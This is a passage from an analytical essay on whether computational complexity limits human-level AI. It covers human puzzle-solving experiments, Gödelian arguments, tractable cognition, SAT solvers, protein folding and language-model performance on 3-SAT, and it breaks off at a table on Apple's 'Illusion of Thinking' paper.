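Most of this evidence, apart from the travelling salesman studies, comes from one group of researchers in Melbourne and Cambridge, so replication by others would be useful. *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty* (Bossaerts, 2026) reviews two decades of such work and concludes that complexity theory predicts human effort and performance, though it can't determine decisively which problems are hardest.

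### What small puzzles cannot show

The largest puzzle in these experiments had 120 points, and most were far smaller. The theorems concern problems that grow without limit, and no experiment on people can test such growth directly. Franco and colleagues kept the size of each problem fixed, so their results don't show the effect of increasing size.

Failing within a time limit also doesn't prove that a person lacks a polynomial-time method. Someone who needed 10 minutes to solve a knapsack problem with 12 items and 40 minutes for one with 24 might have such a method and still fail both with a four-minute limit.

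Linear and exponential growth can look similar over a small range. In Dry and colleagues' experiment, the time people took grew about ninefold between 10 and 120 points. An increase of 2% with each extra point would produce about the same growth. At 1,000 points, however, linear growth would give a time of about half an hour, and 2% growth would give roughly 240 years. The measured times fit linear growth better, but they are for drawing tours about 11% longer than the shortest. Nobody has measured how the time would grow if people had to continue until they found the shortest tour.

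The experiments make it very unlikely that people have a fast method that solves every instance, though they don't rule it out. Such a method would have to fail on knapsack problems with a dozen items and formulas with five variables, yet work on larger ones.

### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

A more radical challenge comes from people who think human minds can do things that no algorithm can do at any speed. John Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, argued for this in 1961 using Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For any machine that proves statements of arithmetic and never contradicts itself, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that is true exactly when the machine doesn't prove it. If the machine proved G, it could also prove that it had proved G, which amounts to proving that G is false, so it would contradict itself. The machine therefore never proves G, which means G is true. Lucas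 pointed out that a person can follow this reasoning and see that G is true. Since this works for any such machine, he concluded that no machine is equivalent to a human mind.

Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He applied it to what mathematicians can come to see as certain, leaving aside the mistakes they make on the way. The argument is appealing because mathematicians don't seem to work from a fixed list of rules. They sometimes accept a new axiom because they understand what it means, and it is hard to say what program would do the same.

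The reply from human limits works only if a machine could share people's strengths as well as their failures. If Lucas and Penrose are right, people recognize truths that no program can recognize, so no program can match them on every task they perform, no matter how many 3-SAT formulas people get wrong. The reply would still be correct that complexity isn't what blocks human-level AI, because the obstacle would remain even for a computer with unlimited time. But it wouldn't help anyone build human-level AI from ordinary computers.

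Hilary Putnam gave the standard answer in 1960. The person in Lucas's argument has shown only that *if* the machine is consistent, G is true, which the machine can also prove. To assert G itself, the person has to know that the machine is consistent, and nobody knows this about a machine complicated enough to be a plausible model of a mathematician. Experts can be wrong about the consistency of much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that it contained a contradiction.

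Penrose can answer that mathematicians correct such mistakes, and that his argument is about what they accept after careful reflection. Even so, the argument would show at most that they can't know both that a particular algorithm is the one they use and that it is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. They could still be using a sound algorithm without knowing it. Penrose found it implausible that natural selection would produce such an algorithm, but that is a much weaker argument than a theorem.

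The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave a shorter reply to Lucas in 1962, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. It would be odd to conclude that everyone else has a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

### A proposed test

*What's Hard for Computers Is Easy for Humans*, a Mind Matters article by Eric Holloway, a computer engineer at the Walter Bradley Center, proposes an experiment to settle whether people solve hard instances. Holloway would find an NP-complete problem that people solve easily, then choose instances too large for any computer to solve in the lifetime of the universe. If people still solved them, he sees three possible explanations: the instances happened to be easy, the mind has access to a special algorithm for NP-complete problems, or the mind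 operates on a non-physical plane. He would rule out the first by picking instances at random and running many tests.

To his credit, Holloway proposes a test that his side could fail. If people passed it, the reply would lose its main premise. Even then, complexity would block human-level AI only if computers couldn't efficiently simulate what people were doing.

For the test to be fair, it would have to use instances that the best programs fail on and count only exact answers. Choosing instances at random doesn't guarantee that they are hard, since random 3-SAT formulas with two clauses per variable are easy even when they are enormous. Having many possible solutions doesn't guarantee hardness either. Holloway observes that a problem with 266 yes-or-no variables has more possible solutions than the universe has particles. But SAT solvers don't check them one at a time, and they routinely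 handle random formulas with 250 variables near the threshold.

Holloway thinks games such as chess and Go are promising candidates for hard instances that people can solve. He argues that computers are vastly inferior to people "on an equal playing field" and that people might win every time on slightly larger boards, but he doesn't report any games on such boards. Chess on an n×n board is also a poor choice because a winning strategy generally has no short certificate that anyone could check.

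Nobody appears to have found a problem that passes the test. In the experiments so far, people fail on instances that a laptop solves immediately. Holloway writes that if no such problem turns up, we can safely conclude that the mind is probably reducible to a computer program. He concedes too much, since a mind could have abilities that no program has and still be bad at puzzles. But the reply only requires that people are bad at the puzzles.

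### Which people?

"Human level" could refer to one person working alone, an expert with paper and software, or a whole scientific community working for decades. These fail on very different instances, so the choice determines which instances a machine can fail on and still count as human level.

Suppose an AI system has to find the shortest tour of 24 cities, and its answer is 5% too long.

| Human standard | How people do | Does the reply excuse the machine? |
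|---|---|---|
| One person, unaided, in 48 seconds | 11% too long on average | Yes |
| The best of about 139 people working separately | 0.3% too long on average | No |
| An expert with software | Exactly right | No |
| Researchers over several decades | Exactly right, even for one map of 85,900 cities | No |

The first two rows come from an experiment by Yan and colleagues, who found the shortest tours with Concorde. Researchers developed this program over many years, and it also solved the 85,900-city instance. Under the reply, even the strictest standard wouldn't require a machine to find the shortest tour of the 1.9 million cities on the world map, because researchers have only come close to finding it.

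If the human expert can run software such as Concorde, the machine should be able to run it too for a fair comparison, and the task is then mostly to recognize the problem and call the right program. If the expert can also use the AI system being tested, the standard rises whenever the system improves, and the system can never do better than tie. A useful definition of human-level AI therefore has to state which tools people may use, and as of what date.

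Groups do better than individuals partly because comparing answers is easy. On the hardest of Murawski and Bossaerts's knapsack puzzles, under 3% of attempts succeeded. If a hundred people each had that chance independently, the chance that at least one was right would be over 90%, and the group could identify the right answer by adding up the values in each. But adding people helps little when the search grows exponentially. If all eight billion people on Earth divided up an exhaustive search of a 3-SAT formula, they could handle only about 33 more variables than one person could in the same time.

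## Why heuristics work on some instances, and why that needs explaining

People fail on small puzzles that are built to be hard, yet they get through most days without a serious failure of planning or inference. The usual explanation, which is probably true, is that they use heuristics, but this doesn't explain why the heuristics work so often.

On MacGregor and Ormerod's ten-point maps, the rule of always going to the nearest unvisited place gave tours that were 6.0% longer than the shortest. Suppose instead that six towns lie on a straight road, at kilometres −10, −2, 0, 1, 5 and 21, and a driver starting at 0 must visit them all and return. The rule sends the driver to 1, −2, 5, −10 and 21, then home, for a total of 78 kilometres. That is 26% more than the 62 kilometres it takes to drive to one end of the road, then the other, then home. The rule is the same in both cases, so the difference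 in how well it does must come from the maps.

### The tractable cognition thesis

Cognitive scientists have argued about this for decades, because many of their theories describe the mind as solving NP-hard problems. In Paul Thagard's theory of belief, for example, some beliefs support each other and others conflict, and the mind accepts or rejects each one to satisfy as many of these relations as possible. Finding the best combination is NP-hard.

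The philosopher Marcello Frixione argued in 2001 that a theory of the mind has to describe something a mind could feasibly compute. Iris van Rooij named this idea in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008) and stated it more carefully, as the claim that computational tractability constrains human cognitive capacities. Van Rooij is also the first author of the 2024 paper on the Ingenia theorem, but that theorem is about how hard it is to find a human-like system, not what a mind can run.

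Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018), in *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, defend the thesis on the grounds that people have finite time and resources, so a process that needs millions of years, or more particles than the universe contains, can't be how anyone thinks. They add that experiments use simplified versions of everyday tasks. If the process a theory describes can handle six objects in a laboratory but would take centuries with the contents of a kitchen, the theory doesn't explain how people cook.

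The thesis supports the reply from human limits, since it implies that people have no fast method that solves every instance of an NP-hard problem. But if people don't solve the general problem, they must solve some easier problem, and anyone who gives that reply should have a theory that identifies it.

### What the word "heuristic" leaves out

Many theorists instead keep the claim that the mind solves an NP-hard problem, and say it does so with a heuristic. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, argue that this makes a theory inconsistent. A heuristic gives the wrong answer on some inputs. For those inputs, the theory predicts both the right answer, which the mind is supposed to compute, and the wrong one, which the heuristic produces.

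A theory might hold that people choose the most valuable selection and that they use the greedy rule to do it. These two claims conflict in the three-item knapsack puzzle from the previous section, where the most valuable selection is the two $7 items but the greedy rule takes the $9 item.

Unless P = NP, the heuristic must make infinitely many errors. Those errors can still be very rare, so this doesn't refute a defender who claims only that the heuristic nearly always works. But the defender still has to explain why the errors are rare.

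Combining heuristics doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose we had ten fast heuristics, and for every satisfiable 3-SAT formula at least one of them found a solution. A computer could then solve every formula quickly by running all ten and checking each result.

Another defence is that heuristics come close to the right answer, but if P ≠ NP, no fast method for Thagard's problem can always get within a fixed number of verdicts of the best set. Suppose a fast method always returned a set of 100 verdicts that differed from the best set in at most three places. There are only 166,751 ways to change up to three of the 100 verdicts, so a computer could try them all and keep the best, which would be an exact solution. The same argument works for any fixed number of differences.

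This argument is about how much the verdicts differ, not how well they score. In 1995, Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a fast algorithm that guarantees, on average, about 87.8% of the best possible score when applied to Thagard's problem. Two sets of beliefs can have similar scores and disagree about almost everything, so a good score isn't enough for a theory of what people believe, though it may be enough for a machine that only has to perform well.

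A lower standard doesn't always make a problem easier, either. Suppose a fast randomized method had a 51% chance of giving the right yes or no on each 3-SAT formula. The majority verdict of 50,000 independent runs would be wrong only about four times in a million, so the method would effectively solve 3-SAT. By contrast, 2-SAT is easy even though every answer must be correct. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that giving up perfection is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a problem tractable.

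Some theorists say instead that people only behave *as if* they were computing the function the theory describes. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, examine five readings of the phrase and find that none avoids the problem of intractability. This seems right, at least where the theory covers every input, because a system that always behaves as if it had solved 3-SAT must give the correct answer to every instance, and so does solve it.

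A better defence is that the heuristic gets the right answer on every input people actually encounter. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham accept that this could be true. But then the mind solves a restricted problem, and the restriction explains why the heuristic works. The theorist has to describe the restriction, give a reason to think it holds, and show that it makes the problem tractable.

### Inference on easy networks

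Theories that describe the mind as a Bayesian reasoner have the same difficulty. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) discusses finding the "most probable explanation", such as the most likely combination of diseases given a patient's symptoms. This task is NP-hard, and so is finding a combination whose probability is close to the highest, or even one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 1%.

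Yet people who program approximate methods for such models often find the methods fast and accurate. Kwisthout and colleagues attribute this to the inputs, saying that the programs do well on the kinds of network for which the task is tractable.

One such kind has low treewidth, a measure of how far a network is from being a tree. The variables in a network can be grouped into overlapping clusters that are themselves connected like a tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest cluster when the grouping keeps that cluster as small as possible. A computer can then find an exact answer by working through the network one cluster at a time. If a network has 100 yes-or-no variables and no cluster has more than five, each cluster has at most 32 combinations of values, or about 3,200 in total, compared with 2^100 for the whole network.

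Low treewidth would explain why inference is feasible, if people's knowledge has it. Psychologists would need to test whether it does, because a program's success on networks chosen by a researcher doesn't show how people's knowledge is structured.

### Where good heuristics come from

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks the mind has an "adaptive toolbox" of simple rules, and his *Why Heuristics Work* (2008) describes the study of which environments make particular rules succeed or fail. For example, someone who knows little about tennis can predict the winner of a match fairly well by picking the player whose name they recognize. This works because winning makes players famous. It would fail in a sport where players became famous for reasons unrelated to winning.

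That explains one rule, but people also have to acquire the right rules and know when to use them. Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018) argue in *Demons of Ecological Rationality* that adapting in this way, whether through evolution or learning, is itself intractable.

*Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019) develops the argument with a model in which each heuristic is a short list of cues. Someone answering the phone might hang up if the caller asks for a password, stay on the line if they recognize the voice, and otherwise ask for a name. A toolbox consists of several such lists and another list for choosing among them. The problem is to find a toolbox of limited size that picks a satisfactory action in a large enough share of situations.

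A list that checks five of 100 possible cues in order and chooses among ten actions can take about 3 × 10^17 forms, and a toolbox contains several lists. Rich and colleagues also prove that finding a good toolbox is NP-hard. It remains hard when a good toolbox is guaranteed to exist, and even when the environment changes one small step at a time and the agent starts each step with a toolbox that worked before.

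*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to two other theories that rely on evolution to solve the hard part of the problem. One holds that the mind consists entirely of specialized modules, and the other that it makes the best use of limited computing resources. An agent that considers every option and picks the best is easy to evolve, because a short program can carry out an exhaustive search, but the agent would take far too long to decide anything.

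These results have the weakness that Guerzhoy found in the Ingenia theorem. They cover every possible environment, including ones built to encode a hard puzzle, whereas our ancestors had to adapt only to the Earth. Evolution also never guaranteed success, and most species that have ever lived are extinct. The theorems therefore don't show that people lack a good toolbox, and Rich and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Rich and colleagues suggest that the world must be "friendly" to both thinking and evolution, but admit that this isn't yet an explanation.

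### Fixed-parameter tractability

Complexity theorists have a way of stating exactly how an instance can be friendly. They choose a parameter k, a number that measures some feature of the instance, such as the treewidth of a network. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for k if some algorithm solves every instance in at most

f(k) × n^c

steps. Here n is the size of the instance, f is any function of k alone, and c is a constant that does not depend on k. The function f may grow extremely fast, but as long as k stays small, large instances remain manageable.

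The usual example is vertex cover. Suppose a museum wants to place cameras at the junctions of its corridors so that every corridor has a camera at one end or the other. Deciding whether k cameras are enough is NP-complete. But there is a simple method:

1. Pick a corridor that no camera covers yet.
2. One of its two ends must have a camera, so try each end in turn.
3. Repeat until every corridor is covered or there are no cameras left.

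Each choice doubles the number of cases and uses up one of the k cameras, so there are at most 2^k cases. If the work in each case is proportional to the number of junctions n, the method takes about 2^k × n steps. For k = 10 and n = 100, that is 102,400 steps, while checking every set of junctions would mean checking 2^100, or about 10^30, sets.

That comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, because anyone with ten cameras would search only sets of ten or fewer junctions. The table includes this smaller search, at a billion steps a second.

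| Method, with 10 cameras | 100 junctions | 1,000 junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Try every set of junctions | 40 trillion years | 3 × 10^284 years |
| Try every set of ten junctions | 5 hours | 8 million years |
| Choose an end of each uncovered corridor | 0.1 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |

With 50 cameras and 100 junctions, however, the last method would need more than three years.

Van Rooij used this idea to revise the tractable cognition thesis, because requiring polynomial time for all inputs would rule out theories that might be true of the inputs people encounter. She proposed that human capacities are limited to functions that are fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that are small in practice.

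The travelling salesman problem shows how this could apply to people. On a flat map, if every city is on the outer boundary, the shortest tour goes around it. Only the cities inside the boundary make the problem difficult, and van de Pol and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of those cities. MacGregor and Ormerod designed their 1996 experiments to test whether this number also determines how hard a map is for people, and concluded that it does. Michael Lee and Douglas Vickers disputed their conclusion in 2000, so the match between the theorem and human performance is suggestive at best.

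*Tractability and the computational mind* reviews other evidence. In several cases, people can do a task that isn't tractable for all inputs but is fixed-parameter tractable. In one case of social reasoning, though, the tasks people found harder were not the ones with higher computational complexity.

### Industrial SAT formulas

The best evidence that structure can make an NP-complete problem easier to solve comes from engineering. Companies use SAT solvers to check chip designs and software, and *Complexity no Bar to AI* mentions planning problems that translate into formulas with millions of variables and clauses. Solvers can often handle these formulas, although random formulas with a few hundred variables can take a long time.

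Most of these solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in the mid-1990s. The solver guesses the value of one variable at a time and works out which other values each guess forces. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the guesses that caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination.

Suppose a formula contains the clauses (¬a ∨ ¬x ∨ y) and (¬a ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬y). The solver sets a to true, then guesses values for 40 unrelated variables, then sets x to true. The first clause now forces y to be true and the second forces it to be false. This contradiction doesn't depend on the 40 variables, so the solver learns the clause (¬a ∨ ¬x), returns to the point where it set a, and makes x false. A simpler program that only undid its latest guess could run into the same contradiction again under each of the 2^40 (about a trillion)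 settings of the unrelated variables.

Clause learning helps most when a contradiction has a few local causes, because the learned clause is then short and rules out a large part of the search. In a random formula near the threshold, contradictions tend to involve many variables, so each learned clause rules out little.

In 2003, Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman described another kind of structure, the backdoor. A backdoor is a set of variables that, once assigned values, let a simple, fast procedure settle the rest of the formula. They reported that a formula about delivering packages had 6,783 variables and a backdoor of 12. Anyone who knew the backdoor would need to try at most 2^12 = 4,096 settings of those 12 variables. SAT is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in the size of a known backdoor.

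But there are about 2 × 10^37 ways to choose 12 variables out of 6,783, so a solver can't find the backdoor by trying them all. It uses further heuristics to decide which variables to set first, and their success needs explaining too. Researchers have also proposed that solvers do well because instances have low treewidth or because their variables divide into loosely connected communities. In a 2020 review, Vijay Ganesh and Moshe Vardi still considered the question open.

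Solvers probably succeed on industrial formulas partly because people designed the chips and programs behind them. Engineers build a chip from modules with few connections between them, partly so that they can understand it. Solvers fail where designers have deliberately removed any useful structure. For example, recovering the key of a modern cipher can also be written as a SAT formula, often a much smaller one than solvers handle in industry, but no solver can recover the key of a well-designed cipher at full strength.

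### The tour of 85,900 places

The largest travelling salesman instance in the standard test collection also came from a chip. Its 85,900 points were places a machine had to visit while making the chip at Bell Laboratories in the 1980s. In 2006, David Applegate, Robert Bixby and colleagues proved that a tour Helsgaun had found was the shortest. The proof took a combined total of about 136 years of computing time on many processors running in parallel.

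Their program, Concorde, starts with an easier problem. It chooses links between cities so that each city has two and the total length is as short as possible. The links need not form a single tour, and fractions of a link are allowed. The total can't be longer than the shortest tour, so it is a lower bound on that tour's length. Concorde then adds constraints that every tour satisfies but the current result doesn't, which raises the bound.

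Suppose six cities form two triangles with sides of 1 kilometre, and the triangles are 10 kilometres apart. The shortest way to give each city two links is to go around each triangle separately, for a total of 6 kilometres. That isn't a tour, because the triangles aren't connected. Every tour must cross the gap at least twice. Adding this rule raises the lower bound on the tour's length from 6 to 24 kilometres, since two links must be at least 10 kilometres long and the other four at least 1.

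For most maps people have tested, simple rules like these bring the lower bound within about 1% of the shortest tour's length. Concorde can then discard most possibilities without examining them, because their lower bounds exceed the length of a tour it has already found. More complicated rules and some branching close the remaining gap.

Stefan Hougardy and Xianghui Zhong later constructed flat maps on which the simple rules leave a much larger gap, approaching a quarter of the length of the shortest tour. Concorde took several days to solve one of their 200-point maps, more than a million times as long as it takes for an ordinary map of that size. Its success therefore depends on how close the bound comes to the length of the shortest tour, and isn't explained by the number of cities or the flatness of the map. Nobody has proved that the bound will always be close on maps from practical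 work.

### What a defender of the reply must add

The reply from human limits can support its narrow conclusion without a theory of why people's heuristics work. But a defender who also argues that a particular kind of machine will do as well as people has to say which restriction makes human tasks tractable, and why the machine's tasks will satisfy it.

A defender might propose that people's everyday planning seldom involves more than a few goals that interfere with one another. The defender would then need a proof that planning is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of such goals, and observations showing that the number is small in ordinary life. Plausible guesses about which restrictions make a task tractable can be wrong. Van de Pol and colleagues proved that, in their model, reasoning about other people's minds doesn't become tractable when the number of layers is limited, as in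 "she thinks that I think that she knows", although many researchers had thought the layers made it hard.

We have good reason to expect machines to meet the same kinds of instance as people, because a machine that does people's jobs works with the same streets, sentences and circuits. People have arranged many of these to be manageable, for example by numbering houses in order and dividing large projects into parts that different teams can finish separately. Machines also have finite resources, which is why *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence* (Besold and Robere, 2013) applies a version of the tractable cognition thesis to AI.

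However, the instance a system has to solve depends on how it represents the task as well as on the world. Someone cooking dinner for eight keeps track of perhaps a dozen things, such as when the oven will be free. A machine that represented every object in the kitchen and every possible interaction between them would face a far larger and more complicated planning problem for the same dinner. A defender therefore has to show that the machine will also learn to leave out what people leave out, or find another representation that keeps the problem tractable. Training on human writing and behaviour probably helps, because it exposes a system to the concepts people use to divide problems up, but that is a claim about particular training methods and needs evidence from the systems they produce.

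## How AI systems fare on problems that are hard in the worst case

Mathematical proof is a good place to look for that evidence because few tasks are harder in the worst case, people succeed at it only some of the time, and AI systems have recently improved at it very quickly.

### Searching for proofs

Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artifical Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, apply an updated version of Lighthill's argument to mathematics. It has three premises:

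1. Discovering proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and the complexity of deciding which statements have proofs accurately measures how difficult it is.
2. For a wide range of the axiom systems that mathematicians use, that complexity is very high.
3. When a problem's complexity is that high, no computer that people could build and use can decide arbitrary instances of it.

They conclude that AI will not substantially reduce the difficulty of finding proofs.

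Premise 2 rests partly on the theorem, discussed in Turing's 1947 lecture, that no machine can always tell whether a statement has a proof. For arithmetic without multiplication, a machine can always tell in principle, but some statements would take too long in practice. In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that any method for deciding every statement about adding whole numbers takes more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statements of n symbols, where c is a fixed number above zero. If c were 0.1, some statement of 100 symbols would take more than 10^308 steps. Unlike the intractability of 3-SAT, this result doesn't depend on P ≠ NP.

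The second half of premise 1 is the weak point, because the theorems concern arbitrary statements, most of which mathematicians would never ask about. Dean and Naibo raise this objection and take it seriously. They give the example of primality testing, where a quick test for numbers of the form 2^m − 1 existed long before a comparably fast test for all numbers. The questions mathematicians choose might likewise be easier than arbitrary ones, though they might also be harder. Rabin drew attention to this issue in 1974, and Dean and Naibo know of no systematic attempt to settle it.

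Computers helped to answer the three open questions examined here. The oldest, the Robbins problem from the 1930s, is whether three short axioms imply all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". A mathematician had already shown that it would be enough to derive from the axioms that "x or y" equals x for some x and y. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP found two such expressions, with a derivation of only 13 lines, after eight days and about 2.6 million attempts to rewrite one expression as another.

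A SAT solver settled a question about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 that satisfy a² + b² = c². Suppose someone colours every number from 1 to n red or blue. Ronald Graham asked whether some triple must be all one colour once n is large enough. In 2016 Marijn Heule and colleagues found a colouring that avoids this for n = 7,824 and proved that none exists for n = 7,825. The formula for n = 7,825 has 3,745 variables, which gives about 10^1127 possible assignments. The solver took about four years of processor time, and its proof filled 200 terabytes.

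The third result came from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model. The problem involves a deck of 6,561 cards, one for each combination of eight features with three options each. A cap set is a collection of these cards in which no three are, on every feature, either all the same or all different. FunSearch used the language model to write short programs that rank the cards. It then built a cap set from each ranking by taking the cards in order and skipping any that completed a forbidden triple, and it gave the best programs back to the model to improve. After about 2.5 million rounds, it had found a cap set of 512 cards, beating the previous record of 496.

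Dean and Naibo call all three methods brute force, because the programs generated candidates and tested them without using knowledge of the subject. They also observe that each result amounts to the claim that some finite object exists, so a long enough search will find the object if it exists. Many famous open questions don't have this form. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and checking even numbers one by one could refute it but never prove it. Dean and Naibo therefore expect AI's influence on mathematics to be evolutionary rather than revolutionary.

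"Brute force" seems a misleading name for a search that examines so few of the possible assignments. No computer could examine all 10^1127 of them, and Dean and Naibo wonder whether anything other than luck explains the success of such searches. The point about finite objects is also weaker than it looks, because a proof is a finite object too, as they acknowledge. If Goldbach's conjecture has a proof, a search could find it, and success depends on how well a system can guide that search.

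AI systems have become far better at hard mathematics problems since 2024, when Dean and Naibo knew of no famous open question that a computer had resolved. In July 2025 the research institute Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, and the best system at the time solved about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on a corrected set of 43, and that Epoch now considers the test saturated. But these problems have known answers that a program can check, so they are not open questions, and a system can score well without writing a proof.

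The claimed disproofs of the exponential time hypothesis are a better test. They don't fit Dean and Naibo's description, because the prover has to show that an algorithm is fast enough on every formula, however large, and testing it on individual formulas can't establish that. The same is true of the claimed proofs that VP ≠ VNP.

In October 2026 OpenAI also released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which it describes in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). One contains a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which is on Dean and Naibo's list of famous open questions. Many come with Lean proofs. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the others could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, mathematicians have to check that the formal statement matches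 the manuscript's claim. A collection of successes also doesn't show how often the model failed, so it can't show how hard a typical open question is.

If even a modest share of this work holds up, Dean and Naibo's forecast was too cautious. Their theorems are unaffected, since none of these systems can decide arbitrary statements. The most likely mistake is the assumption that the complexity of deciding arbitrary statements measures the difficulty of the statements mathematicians care about.

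They say that computers will find open questions difficult for essentially the same reason that people do, which is close to the reply from human limits. Their argument therefore gives no reason to expect machines to do worse than people.

### Protein folding

People sometimes cite protein folding as an example of AI solving an NP-hard problem. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein couldn't find its shape by trying every possible one. If each of 100 amino acids could take three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10^47 shapes, yet many proteins fold in less than a second.

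The NP-hardness results are about simplified models. In the best known one, the protein is a string of beads on a grid, and each bead either repels water or doesn't. The energy of a shape falls by one unit for every pair of water-repelling beads that are adjacent on the grid but not on the string. For example, a string of four beads whose two ends repel water has no such pair when it is straight and one when it is bent into a square, so the square is its lowest-energy shape. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the lowest-energy shape on a three-dimensional grid is NP-hard, by constructing strings that encode the problem of packing items into boxes. Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a two-dimensional grid.

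AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind developed, solves the different problem of predicting the shape that a natural protein takes. DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had measured, so it doesn't have to search for the lowest energy. It also compares the protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. If two positions far apart on the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein. In a 2020 competition that compared predictions with newly measured structures, AlphaFold's typical error in backbone position was about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom, while the next best entrant's was nearly three.

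AlphaFold's ability to predict protein structures doesn't contradict any theorem. The hardness proofs apply to methods that must work for every string of beads, including those that encode packing puzzles, while AlphaFold has to work only for proteins that have survived natural selection. A protein that folds slowly or unreliably is usually useless or harmful, so natural selection tends to remove it. AlphaFold also isn't guaranteed to be right, and its accuracy drops considerably for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives.

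Proteins don't solve the NP-hard problem either. Some, such as the serpins in human blood, work in a shape that doesn't have the lowest energy. Aaronson argued in 2005 that a protein built to encode a hard puzzle would probably get stuck in a higher-energy shape and leave the puzzle unsolved. So protein folding is a good example of a task that is easier than the NP-hard problem used to describe it. The examples that made this easier task learnable took decades of laboratory work to produce.

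### Language models on 3-SAT

Language models have done much worse on 3-SAT itself. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested five models on random formulas with at most 10 variables and 110 clauses. In one version, each clause became a diner with likes and dislikes, and the model had to choose dishes that met at least one preference of every diner, or answer that no such choice existed.

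Four of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well on easy formulas but got only about 10% right near the threshold where random formulas stop being satisfiable. The fifth, DeepSeek R1, was trained to reason at length before answering, and it was more accurate near the threshold than the others were on easy formulas. Its written reasoning resembled a SAT solver's search, including the backtracking, but it sometimes stopped with branches unexplored or missed one of 48 clauses. Its search was also less orderly when the formula was presented as a menu rather than a list of numbers, which suggests that its skill depended partly on a familiar format.

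Complexity theory doesn't explain these failures. A formula with ten variables has only 1,024 possible assignments, and a laptop can check them all almost instantly. Formulas in the "hard region" are hard only compared with others of the same size.

Later models have done better on small formulas. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 both solved a formula with 12 variables and 52 clauses in *BeyondBench* (2025), though one formula is very little evidence. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested 12 models on more than 2,700 formulas. Its first test used formulas with 75 variables and 3.5 to 5.5 clauses per variable. Most of the models called almost everything satisfiable, so they scored close to 100% on formulas with few clauses and close to zero on those with many. Only GPT-5 answered "satisfiable" steadily less often as clauses were added, but its answers shifted much more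 gradually than the correct ones.

Zhang and colleagues then used pairs of formulas so that a model could not score well by always giving the same answer. They took an unsatisfiable formula and changed it slightly, for instance by negating one variable in one clause, until it became satisfiable. A model got credit only if it judged both formulas correctly. Tossing a coin or always answering "satisfiable" would give the right answer for half the formulas, but coin tosses would get credit for only 25% of pairs, and always answering "satisfiable" would get none.

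GPT-5 got 79% of pairs right with 25 variables. With 50 variables it got 35%, but that figure is unreliable because only about a fifth of its runs finished in time. Models that don't reason at length typically got fewer than 20% of pairs right at 25 variables or more. All these formulas had 3.5 to 4 clauses per variable, somewhat below the threshold.

Testing in pairs can also reveal differences between models with the same accuracy. Suppose two models each judge 200 formulas, in 100 pairs, and each makes 40 mistakes, for an accuracy of 80%. If the first model's mistakes all fall in the same 20 pairs and the second's are spread across 40, the first gets 80 pairs fully right and the second only 60. The second model more often misses the small change that makes a formula satisfiable.

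GPT-5's failures on formulas with 25 variables probably don't show that it falls short of human ability, because an unaided person is unlikely to do well on them either. People in Franco and colleagues' experiment already made mistakes with five variables, though nobody has given people and language models the same formulas under the same conditions. An expert with software would get every formula right, since Zhang and colleagues used an ordinary SAT solver to produce the answer key, but a fair comparison would give the model the solver too. The model would still need the skill to translate problems correctly for the solver, because real tasks don't arrive as lists of clauses.

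GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these results provide little evidence about the strongest current systems. They do show that a language model can produce impressive mathematics and still be unreliable at a mechanical search, so the two abilities are less closely connected than the label "reasoning" suggests.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, reports the most widely discussed failures. The researchers gave language models four kinds of puzzle that can be made larger while the rules stay the same. They mainly tested "reasoning" models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini. They ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size and allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write.

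| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
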